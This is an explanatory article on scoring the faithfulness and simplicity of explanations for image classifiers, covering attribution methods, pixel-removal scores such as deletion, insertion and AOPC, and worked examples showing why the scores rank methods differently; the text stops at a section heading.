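# Why no single simplicity or faithfulness score has superseded the others for evaluating explanations of image classifiers

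## What kinds of explanation does an image classifier get, and what are they for?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "benign mole" or "the digit 4". Most current ones are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. A person can learn very little from those numbers about why a picture got its label. The field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to provide more readable explanations, such as a heat map, a comparable example, an altered picture or a diagram of part of the network. Any of these can misrepresent the network or be too elaborate to use, so researchers have devised scores to grade them. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that proposed such a score or a variant of one, and sorted the scores into 41 kinds.

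### From pixels to a class

The usual small example is a network that reads handwritten digits. MNIST, a public collection, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels that the network receives as a list of 784 numbers. LeNet, a Bell Labs design that banks once used to read cheques, passes this list through several layers. The first layers are convolutional, which means each has a set of filters, or small grids of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. This produces a new grid with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a horizontal edge. After a simple non-linear step, such as setting negative values to zero, the next layer applies its own filters to these grids and can respond to larger shapes.

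The last layer combines everything into ten numbers, one per digit, known as logits. Write *f_c*(*x*) for the logit of class *c* on image *x*. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

*p_c* = exp(*f_c*) / Σ_k exp(*f_k*)

Suppose a classifier gives a handwritten 4 a logit of 9 for "4", 5 for "9", 4 for "7" and 0 for each of the other seven digits. The probabilities are then 97.5% for "4", 1.8% for "9", 0.7% for "7" and almost zero for the rest. Explanations often concern the logit because the probability also depends on the other classes' logits. For example, a pixel that only lowers the logit for "9" still raises the probability of "4". A LeNet in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) labelled 99.11% of the MNIST test images of handwritten digits correctly.

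### Four explanations of the same 4

Imagine that this 4 has an open top, with two uprights whose tips stand a few pixels apart.

An attribution map for a 784-pixel image of a 4 has one number per pixel, drawn as colours over the digit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a division of the credit or blame for one prediction among the input features. The crossbar and the uprights would probably get high values. So might the blank pixels between the tips of the uprights, since ink there would turn the 4 into a 9. The map is meant to show which pixels mattered to this output, on this image, and by how much, but "mattered" has more than one meaning. Hegazy's online textbook, *Deep Learning Interpretability*, separates sensitivity (how much the logit would move if the pixel changed slightly) from attribution in the strict sense (how much of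 the present logit the pixel accounts for). A pixel can be high on one and near zero on the other, yet heat maps of the two look much alike.

Prototype explanations compare an image with examples the network has learned. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) builds a classifier around an autoencoder, a network whose first half compresses an image to a short code and whose second half, the decoder, turns a code back into an image. The classifier learns a set of prototype codes during training and labels a new image by its distance from each. The decoder turns these codes into images, so a user would see the open-topped 4 beside the prototype digits closest to it. This shows which known cases the image resembles, by the network's measure of similarity. Each comparison concerns one image, while the full set of prototypes belongs to the whole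 network. An ordinary LeNet has no prototypes, so the designer has to build them in.

Generated images come in two forms that have little in common beyond being pictures. Feature visualisation does not start from the 4 at all. It searches for the image that excites a chosen neuron or class output most, typically by starting from noise and repeatedly nudging the pixels uphill:

*x** = argmax_x [ *a*(*x*) − λ‖*x*‖² ]

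where *a*(*x*) is the activation of the chosen unit and the λ term keeps pixel values from growing without limit. The search space is enormous. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) puts the number of possible black-and-white images at MNIST's size at 2 to the power 784, most of them nonsensical, and the optimum for "4" need not look like a digit. (DeepDream, a well-known variant, starts from an ordinary photograph and exaggerates the patterns the network responds to.) One can also skip the optimisation and pick the real image with the highest activation from a dataset, an option that *DORA* (2022) counts in the same family. Either way the result concerns a neuron or a class and no particular input.

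A counterfactual image, by contrast, is a copy of the open-topped 4, changed as little as possible to make the classifier assign another class. Adding a few dark pixels to join the tips might be enough for "9". The counterfactual shows what would have had to be different about this one image to change its classification.

A circuit is a part of the network itself. For this digit it might consist of two first-layer filters that respond to vertical edges, a later filter that responds when two uprights stand apart with nothing between them, and the connections from there to the logits for "4" and "9". To check whether a given LeNet contains anything this tidy, a researcher could switch these units off and see whether the network stops telling 4s from 9s, or switch off everything else and see whether it still can. This is called ablation. Because the behaviour spans many images, the explanation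 does too. Circuits stand somewhat outside the literature on scores. Dembinsky and colleagues sort explanations into feature attributions, concepts, examples (prototypes and counterfactuals), interpretable stand-in models and natural-language text, with no separate category for circuits.

### What people want explanations for

People use explanations for different purposes. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue that the intended user's knowledge and objectives should determine how we evaluate an explanation. A researcher repairing a model needs different things from an explanation than a teacher helping a pupil does.

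One purpose of an explanation is to help people predict the model's output. In a forward simulation test, a participant sees an input and an explanation, then predicts what the model will output. Pinto and Paquette designed such a questionnaire for a network that detects pupils gaming an algebra tutoring program. Their questionnaire also covers a second purpose, which is to help people learn what change would alter the decision. Participants choose which of several edits to the input would flip the label.

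People debugging a classifier use explanations to find spurious cues. Hegazy describes a skin-cancer classifier with dermatologist-level accuracy that had come to rely on rulers in the photographs, because clinicians tend to measure the lesions that worry them. A debugger can identify this fault without being able to predict every output of the model.

Proving a property is more demanding. An engineer may want to prove that no change of up to ten grey levels per pixel changes the class assigned to this 4. There are far too many such altered images to test one by one, so the explanation has to come with a guarantee that covers them all.

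Explanations are also for the people affected by a prediction. A bank customer whose cheque went through for the wrong amount has no access to the network and is unlikely to want to read 784 numbers. Dembinsky and colleagues link XAI to debates over a legal right to an explanation. They also report the hazard that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining it.

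### Faithful, simple, plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Simplicity is how little the explanation contains, counted in pixels, parts, connections or bits. Plausibility is how right it looks to a human. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) splits faithfulness into correctness (nothing but the truth) and completeness (the whole truth). A map that marks only the crossbar of the 4 could be correct and still leave out most of what determined the logit.

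A modified version of MNIST shows how much a plausible explanation can differ from a faithful one. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes Decoy MNIST, in which every image has a 4 × 4 square in each corner. In the training images, the grey level of the squares reveals the label because it is set to 255 − 25*y* for digit *y*, which gives 155 for every 4 and 30 for every 9. In the test images, the grey levels are random. A network trained on plain digits reached 98.7% accuracy, but with the decoys, accuracy fell to 72.5%. A network that used only the squares would get about one in ten test images right, so this one evidently used both the strokes and the squares.

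Suppose an image of a 4 with matching squares in its corners has two attribution maps, one highlighting the strokes and the other the corners. If repainting the corners to level 30 flips the label to "9" while erasing the crossbar changes nothing, then the corner map is faithful for this image and the stroke map is not. Someone debugging the classifier needs the corner map, even though nearly anyone would prefer the stroke map on sight. A simplicity score would not identify the faithful map, because the corner squares cover 64 pixels and a map that highlights a single arbitrary pixel is simpler than either.

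Looking harder at the maps does not help, because each map has two possible explanations, which gives the four cases that Dembinsky and colleagues describe. A map of the strokes may mean that the network uses the strokes and the method reported this correctly, or that the network uses the corners and the method missed it. A map of the corners may mean that the network is flawed and the method reported this correctly, or that the network is sound and the method is faulty. Someone who judges by looks reaches the right conclusion in only the first case. Nauta and colleagues also warn, citing earlier work, that some saliency maps (a common type of attribution map) closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network. On a clean digit, those outlines would look like a very plausible explanation.

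Faithfulness here means faithfulness to the model, which can differ from faithfulness to the data. All four squares in a decoy image have the same grey level, so a network needs only one of them. If it uses the top left, a faithful map marks that square and ignores the other three, which are just as informative. After retraining, the network may use the bottom right instead, and the map should change to match. The developers write in Quantus' *User guidelines* that, when features are correlated, conflicting maps from two training runs do not show that the explanation method is unstable.

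Researchers disagree on how faithful an explanation needs to be. Pinto and Paquette note that some accept approximate explanations that give particular users enough understanding for a particular task. Pinto and Paquette themselves hold that a useful explanation needs to be highly, if not perfectly, faithful.

### Six categories of score

Quantus is a free Python library that computes scores for explanations, mostly for attribution maps. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) grouped its scores into six categories in *Quantus*. Later work has adopted these categories, including *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine several types of data. The last column below compares the number of scores in the 2023 paper with the number on the library's current page, *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*.

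| Category | What it checks | Example | Scores, 2023 / now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether features with high attributions affect the output more | Pixel Flipping: alter pixels in order of attributed importance and watch the class score | 9 / 12 |
| Robustness | Whether the explanation stays stable under slight changes to the input | Max-Sensitivity: the largest change in the map over sampled small perturbations | 4 / 8 |
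| Localisation | Whether the attribution falls on a chosen region, such as the object | Pointing Game: is the top-ranked pixel inside the object? | 6 / 7 |
| Complexity | Whether few features carry the explanation | Sparseness: how unequally the attribution is spread, by the Gini index | 3 / 3 |
| Randomisation | Whether the explanation changes when the model or the target class does | Model Parameter Randomisation Test: scramble the weights and compare the maps | 2 / 4 |
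| Axiomatic | Whether the explanation obeys a stated mathematical rule | Completeness: attributions sum to the output on the image minus the output on a reference image | 3 / 3 |

A robustness score measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the model's output stays roughly the same. A smaller change gets a better score. Pinto and Paquette regard this stability as a precondition of faithfulness. It does not guarantee faithfulness, however, because a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

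The decoy digit also shows that scores from different categories can conflict. The corner map would do well on a faithfulness score but badly on a localisation score that takes the digit as its region of interest. The Quantus guidelines note that a localisation score can be poor, however good the explanation is, if the model does not use the object. They advise that a single score is never enough to judge an explanation method. They also mention a smaller problem, which is that the library's version of a score may differ from the original because some original papers published no code, left out parameter settings or gave no mathematical definition.

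### From anecdote to numbers

For a long time, authors mostly showed a few attractive heat maps and did no further evaluation. Nauta and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which 5% of the papers analysed evaluated their method and quantified the result. They also cite Nunes and Jannach, who found evaluation beyond toy examples in only 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017.

Their review began with a title search of twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020, which returned 606 papers. Of these, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method, and 312 introduced a new one. Among the 312, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included measurements and 22% ran a study with users. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies, or about one in twenty of the 312 papers, involved experts in the field of application. Over the period, the share of purely anecdotal papers fell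 and the share with measurements rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. The reviewers acknowledge that choosing prestigious venues may have made the figures look better.

Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness, completeness, compactness (their term for simplicity) and coherence, meaning agreement with what people already believe. Most of the papers that reported numbers covered one or two of the twelve. Seventy-three covered exactly one, most often coherence, which is the property on which the misleading map of the 4 would have done best.

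Counts of user studies vary greatly with the counting method. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a far larger set of 18,254 papers and found a human study in 128 (0.7%). They read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human testing, so they will have missed studies that appear only in the body of a paper, whereas Nauta and colleagues checked the main text of each paper they reviewed. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would leave the figure at 7%. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a related count, in which 97% of the reviewed works stated that explanations serve users but most had tested no users.

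The growth has been largely in scores that a computer can calculate without human participants. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish 41 kinds of score, 18 of which aim directly at faithfulness. Few of the 41 come with a threshold for what counts as good. They catalogued the scores without running them, and left for future work the question of when the scores agree and when they contradict one another.

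## How do scores based on removing pixels judge an attribution map?

Most automatic tests of an attribution map's faithfulness change some pixels, run the network again and compare the new output with the output one would expect from the map. That expectation depends on the method used to make the map, because a score of 3 for a pixel can be a slope under one method and a share of the output under another.

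### What the numbers in a map claim

Write *f*(*x*) for the logit of the predicted class and *x_i* for the value of pixel *i*. The simplest map is the gradient:

*φ_i* = ∂*f* / ∂*x_i*

The values in a gradient map are meant to measure sensitivity, the rate at which the logit would change if only pixel *i* changed. Many implementations keep only the absolute value, which discards whether the logit would rise or fall. The gradient can also be tiny at a pixel that matters a great deal. In Sarpong and Commey's one-pixel example, *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−5*x*), raising the pixel from 0 to 1 lifts the output from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened.

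Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the pixel's value:

*φ_i* = *x_i* · ∂*f* / ∂*x_i*

This is meant to be the pixel's contribution to the output, and it would be if the network were linear. In the one-pixel example it is still 0.034. If the network represents blank paper as 0, every blank pixel gets a score of 0, even in the decisive gap at the top of the open-topped 4.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with the flattening. It needs a reference image *x′*, often plain black:

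*φ_i* = (*x_i* − *x′_i*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x_i* dα

The method fades the picture in from the reference in a straight line, typically in 20 to 300 steps. For each pixel, it averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. The result is meant to be the pixel's share of the difference *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*). The shares satisfy the completeness axiom because accumulating the gradient along the path gives the total change in *f*. The single pixel in the example now gets the full 0.993. The gap in the 4 still gets 0 if the reference is blank, since those pixels never change.

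Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers a patch *p* with a replacement value and records the drop:

*φ_p* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *p* replaced)

The number claims to be the cost of losing this patch while everything else stays in place.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Imagine restoring the pixels of a blanked image one at a time in random order and noting how much each one raises the output when it arrives. A pixel's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

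*φ_i* = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *d* is the number of pixels, *S* runs over every set of the other pixels, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the pixels in *S* are present. The formula is meant to give the pixel's average contribution across every set of pixels it might join. Calculating this exactly requires 2 to the power *d* outputs, which is generally impractical when *d* is above about 20. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, estimates these contributions by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on a sample of masked images.

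A network with two pixels and the output *x*₁ · *x*₂ shows how much these claims differ. Both pixels are 1, so the output is 1. With a blank reference, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each pixel ½. Occlusion gives each pixel 1, because removing either one reduces the output to 0. If integrated gradients starts from the reference (1, 0) instead, the first pixel gets 0 and the second gets 1, since only the second differs from the reference. Sarpong and Commey use this product to show that maps can differ without any of them being wrong.

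Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards through the layers. Each unit *j* holds some relevance *R_j* and divides it among the units below in proportion to what each one fed into it:

*R_i* = Σ_j ( *z_ij* / Σ_k *z_kj* ) · *R_j*, with *z_ij* = *a_i w_ij*

where *a_i* is the activation of unit *i* and *w_ij* the weight of its connection to *j*. If a unit with relevance 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes back 4 and 2. The total is the same at every layer, so the pixel relevances sum to *f*(*x*). Each claims to be the pixel's share of the evidence, and negative numbers count against the class. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, asked for the evidence that a handwritten 3 was a "9". The stroke missing at the upper left counted against "9" and the stroke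 missing at the lower left counted for it. When the inputs to a unit nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares explode, so a common variant adds a small constant ε.

That variant gives the same map as gradient times input on networks that use rectified linear units (which set negative values to zero) and have no constant bias terms. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used a network without bias terms, so they computed only gradient times input, which takes less computation. Their network classified CIFAR-10, a public set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes.

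Grad-CAM works on the grids *A^k* that the last convolutional layer produces, one grid per filter *k*:

*L* = max( 0, Σ_k α_k *A^k* ), with α_k = the average of ∂*f*/∂*A^k* over all positions

A filter gets a large weight if activating it more strongly would raise the logit. The map, enlarged to the size of the image, is meant to show which coarse regions contain patterns that favour the class. It does not divide the logit among pixels, so its values don't predict how far the output will fall when a given pixel is removed.

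### Attributions should predict changes in the output

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, sort eight scores into three groups according to what an explanation is taken to mean under each score. The strictest interpretation is numerical, meaning that the attributions should predict, or at least track, how much the output changes when pixels change.

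Infidelity takes this literally. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, draw a random change *I* from a chosen distribution, subtract it from the image and measure the actual drop in output. The map's prediction is the sum of the attributions, each multiplied by the change to its pixel. The score is the average squared error:

INFD = E_I [ ( *I* · *φ* − ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) ) )² ]

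Zero is perfect. Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, asks for less. It fixes a subset size, picks a random subset *S* of pixels of that size, sets them to a replacement value, and records both the drop in output and the sum of the attributions over *S*. After many subsets it correlates the two lists:

corr_S ( Σ_{i∈S} *φ_i* , *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *S* replaced) )

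The best score is 1. Because correlation ignores scale, multiplying every attribution by ten does not change this score, though it would make the map's infidelity score much worse. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and the number of possible subsets grows rapidly as their size increases. Evaluators therefore sample subsets, but Bhatt and colleagues warn that a sample may give a poor estimate. Tomsett and colleagues describe a version that replaces one pixel at a time, and even then they sampled 100 pixels per image to save computation.

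Yeh and colleagues also worked out how the map that minimises infidelity depends on the distribution of changes. If each change is a very small change to one pixel, the best map is the gradient. If each change sets one pixel to zero, the best map multiplied by the pixel values is occlusion. If each change sets a group of pixels to zero, with groups weighted by Shapley's formula, the best map multiplied by the pixel values gives the Shapley values. If the only change replaces the image with a reference, any map that satisfies completeness after each attribution is multiplied by its pixel's change scores a perfect zero. Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, because one formula unites many methods, but it also means that the choice of changes largely determines which map scores best. For images they favour removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels removes little information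 while their neighbours are still there.

### Removing the named pixels should hurt

The scores in Shanklin and colleagues' second group evaluate a map as a claim about which pixels the output depends on, rather than as a prediction of amounts. They mostly use the map only to rank the pixels.

Samek and colleagues' score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random colours, most relevant first. The score averages the drop over *L* steps and then over all the images:

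AOPC = 1/(*L* + 1) · Σ_{k=0}^{L} [ *f*(*x*⁽⁰⁾) − *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

where *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after *k* replacements. A high value means that the output fell early. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about whether the map had found the highly relevant regions. They also compared each map with a random ordering, since destroying squares at random lowers the output too.

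*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) computes deletion by setting pixels to zero in batches, starting with the top-ranked, until none are left. It records the probability of the predicted class before the first batch and after each one, plots it against the fraction of pixels removed, and measures the area under the curve, which should be small. With the same steps and replacement value, a low deletion area and a high AOPC are nearly equivalent.

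Comprehensiveness makes a single cut. DeYoung and colleagues devised it for text in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark in which an explanation is a selection of words. For an image the selection *R* can be the *k* pixels or regions with the highest attributions:

COMP = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*)

where *f* is now the probability of the predicted class. High is good. One variant averages the result over selections of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, which brings it close to AOPC. Another score in this group, the prediction gap on important features, adds random noise to the top-ranked features and counts the absolute change. A rise in the output is then as good as a fall.

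### Keeping the named pixels should suffice

The remaining group reverses the test and looks at what the selected pixels can do without the others. Sufficiency, the companion of comprehensiveness, is

SUFF = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*R* alone)

and low is good, because a small loss means that the selection supports the prediction almost unaided.

To compute the insertion score, Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred copy of the image, restore the sharp pixels in order of attribution and measure the area under the curve of the rising probability, which should be large. They start from a blurred image because the classifier might classify an oval patch of sharp pixels on a plain grey canvas as a balloon, and blur avoids such hard edges. For deletion they set pixels to zero instead, because a good classifier can fill in the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings. The insertion score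 is therefore not simply the reverse of the deletion score, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps tend to do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion.

One can also test the pixels that a map ranks lowest. Tomsett and colleagues computed AOPC by removing the least relevant pixels first. A good map should then give a small area, because removing these pixels should barely change the output. The prediction gap on unimportant features is a similar test that uses noise.

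### Four features and three winners

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case small enough to check by hand in which the three kinds of claim come apart. The input has four features, each either present or replaced by zero. One can think of them as four regions of an image. The output depends on which features are present:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All but 1 / all but 2 / all but 3 / all but 4 | 8 / 17 / 18 / 19 |
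| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| One or none | 0 |

Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone therefore lowers the model's output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The three candidate attribution maps assign these features, in order, the values (12, 3, 2, 1), (2, 4, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 4, 3).

To compute infidelity, suppose each change removes one of the four features, all equally likely to be chosen. The map (12, 3, 2, 1) matches every drop, so it scores 0. The map (2, 4, 3, 1) is wrong by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its score, the average squared error, is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 25.5. The map (2, 1, 4, 3) is wrong by 10, 2, 2 and 2, so its score is (100 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 28.

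Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features that each map ranks highest. For (12, 3, 2, 1), these are features 1 and 2. Keeping only these features gives an output of 1, so sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19. Removing them gives an output of 6, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14. The map (2, 4, 3, 1) selects features 2 and 3, and the output is 7 with only these features and 5 without them. The map (2, 1, 4, 3) selects features 3 and 4, and the output is 6 with only these features and 1 without them.

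| Score | (12, 3, 2, 1) | (2, 4, 3, 1) | (2, 1, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (low is good) | **0** | 25.5 | 28 |
| Sufficiency (low is good) | 19 | **13** | 14 |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 14 | 15 | **19** |

Each score ranks a different attribution map highest. Sampling noise can't explain the disagreement, because every output is known exactly. The function is also fairly ordinary. Adding a feature never lowers the output, and dividing every output by 20 would turn the outputs into probabilities.

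The scores disagree because the features interact. If the features simply contributed 12, 3, 2 and 1 to a total of 18, features 1 and 2 would be both the pair that yields the most alone (15) and the pair whose removal lowers the output most (15), and (12, 3, 2, 1) would be the best map by all three scores. In the actual example, removing feature 3 lowers the output by 2 and removing feature 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Either can largely stand in for the other, so a test that removes one feature at a time makes both look unimportant. Feature 1, by contrast, matters a great deal when the others are present but does little with feature 2 alone. Removing it lowers the output by 12, more than removing any other single feature, yet features 1 and 2 by themselves produce an output of only 1.

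The same thing could happen with the decoy digits, whose four corner squares all have the same grey level. Suppose a network could get the label from any one of the squares and ignored the strokes. Blanking one square would not change its output, so a map with zeros everywhere would correctly predict the effect of removing any single square. A map that marked only one square would be sufficient, because the network can classify the digit from that square alone. Only a map that marked all four would include every square that has to be removed to destroy the prediction.

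Even scores that measure the same kind of thing can disagree. Comprehensiveness ranks (2, 1, 4, 3) first only because the selection has two features. With one feature, (12, 3, 2, 1), (2, 4, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 4, 3) score 12, 3 and 2, so (12, 3, 2, 1) is best. With three, they tie at 20. Deletion combines selections of every size. Removing features in the order given by (12, 3, 2, 1) produces outputs of 20, 8, 6, 0 and 0, and the area under that curve is 6. The areas for the other two maps are 8 and 7.25. A lower area is better, so deletion ranks first the map that comprehensiveness ranked last with two features. Insertion, if it starts from the all-zero input, gives the three maps areas of 7.5, 9 and 8.25. Here a higher area is better, so insertion agrees with sufficiency that (2, 4, 3, 1) is best.

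## Why do pixel-removal scores rank the same methods differently?

In the four-feature example, the scores disagreed because the features interacted. With trained networks, scores can also disagree because evaluators remove pixels in different orders or fill in the removed pixels differently.

### Opposite rankings on a small network

Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% test accuracy. On all 10,000 test images, they compared four attribution methods: the absolute gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition (which is related to LRP and gives only positive relevance). They also included an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. They then replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, one by one, with either the dataset's average colour or random colours, and computed AOPC from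 the fall in the predicted class's probability.

When the most relevant pixels are removed first, a large fall in the classifier's score is good. On this test, gradient times input ranked first when removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, and DeepSHAP ranked first when they were replaced with random colours. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, a small fall is good, and the ranking reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, while gradient times input came last and did worse than a random ordering.

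The edge detector did well because of the pixels it ranks lowest. These lie in large areas of even colour, such as a clear sky, and painting them with the average colour removes little that would help the network recognise the object. Its top-ranked pixels did poorly in the opposite test. Painting every pixel along an edge one colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves the edge in place, so the network can still use the shape.

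Gradient times input and DeepSHAP had a different problem. Both give negative values to pixels that count against the predicted class, and removal from the bottom starts with the most negative ones. Removing evidence against a class should raise its probability, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability could rise almost no further. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods beat the random ordering. Part of the reversal therefore came from the network's confidence and had little to do with the quality of the maps.

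Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each score at least ranked the methods consistently from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement among human raters, and treated each image as a rater that ranks the methods:

α = 1 − *D_o* / *D_e*

Here *D_o* is the observed disagreement between the rankings and *D_e* is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, for removing the 100 most relevant pixels and replacing them with the average colour. The edge detector raised this figure because it reliably ranked low. Without it, alpha was 0.37, and using random colours instead of the average reduced it further to 0.13. A method's average score is therefore a poor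 guide to whether its map of a particular image can be trusted. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are, because they tested only one network.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) extended these checks to 14 methods and eight datasets. Most scores ranked the methods more consistently on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, than on larger images, but correlations between different scores were still mostly low. Results also failed to carry over from one dataset to another. For example, DeepSHAP averages the results of another method, DeepLIFT, over several reference images, which takes more computation. By most scores, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60–80% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but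 by almost every score it did worse than DeepLIFT on a majority of MNIST images.

### The replacement value can pick the winner

Tomsett and colleagues had already found that the top-ranked method changed when they replaced removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tried 11 replacements on a much larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Some replacements were single values (zero, the mean or the median). Others added noise, averaged or shuffled nearby pixels, or kept only part of the image's frequency spectrum. For each replacement, they ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion, using over 2,000 images. The ranking changed a great deal with the replacement, and it was just as unstable on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

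Picard and colleagues traced the effect back to linear models, which have none of the complications of a deep network. A model with two pixels is enough to see it:

*f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, with *x* = (1, 5)

The output is 8. The gradient map is (3, 1), which ranks pixel 1 first. Gradient times input gives (3, 5), which ranks pixel 2 first. The table shows the output after one pixel and then both are replaced in each order. In the noise row, the noise is uniform between 0 and 1 and the outputs are averages.

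| Replacement | Pixel 1 first (gradient) | Pixel 2 first (gradient times input) |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 8 → 5 → 0 | 8 → 3 → 0 |
| Add noise | 8 → 9.5 → 10 | 8 → 8.5 → 10 |

When zeros replace the removed pixels, gradient times input has the lower deletion area, 3.5 against 4.5. Picard and colleagues prove that this holds for every linear model. A contribution removed at the first step stays missing at every later step, so removing the largest contributions first gives the lowest area. Gradient times input computes exactly these contributions. Integrated gradients, occlusion and the RISE attribution method rank the pixels in the same order in a linear model, so they tie with it for the lowest area.

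Noise changes both pixels by the same average amount, 0.5, whatever their original values, so only the weights affect the average change in output. Pixel 1 shifts the output by 1.5 and pixel 2 by 0.5, so the plain gradient is better if one scores the size of the change. In their second proposition, Picard and colleagues state that the plain gradient minimises deletion in this case, but the sign is wrong. Noise with a positive average raises the output when the weight is positive, so starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest curve. The proposition would hold as written if the noise were subtracted.

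Both maps describe the model correctly, but the gradient shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel, while gradient times input shows how much each pixel contributes to it. The evaluator's choice of replacement value determines which map scores well, though the evaluator may not notice this.

Picard and colleagues' result is compatible with the high correlations that Gevaert and colleagues report. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found that deletion scores correlated at between 0.75 and 0.87 when they switched between the dataset mean, blur and random values. However, they calculated these correlations across images for each method and then averaged over the methods. If a new replacement worsened Grad-CAM's score by the same amount on every image, the correlation for Grad-CAM would still be perfect, but Grad-CAM could fall several places in the ranking. They also masked at most 15%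 of the pixels for deletion, so the replacements had less chance to distort the image. Picard and colleagues' result is therefore the relevant one for choosing a method.

### Images the network has never seen the like of

A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is out of distribution, meaning that the network was not trained on images like it, so its output may be unreliable. When the output falls, the evaluator cannot tell whether the cause is the loss of evidence or the strangeness of the image.

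Picard and colleagues measured strangeness by comparing the network's internal activations on an altered image with those on the most similar training image, and information loss by how far the logits fell. Ordinary replacements that removed more information also made the image stranger, so none did well on both measures.

Insertion's ranking of the methods changed much less than deletion's across the 11 replacements, but this stability may not make it the more dependable score. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and on average 80% of its score came from images that were still out of distribution. Deletion starts from the intact photograph and gets most of its score from images that are still close to normal. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion favours whichever map gets the image back to something familiar in the fewest steps. If so, insertion's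 ranking is stable because it mainly reflects how the network handles out-of-distribution images, so its stability is a poor reason to trust it.

The network can confidently assign a class to an image that looks empty to a person. It did so with most of the replacements when the image contained nothing else.

### Retraining on the damaged images

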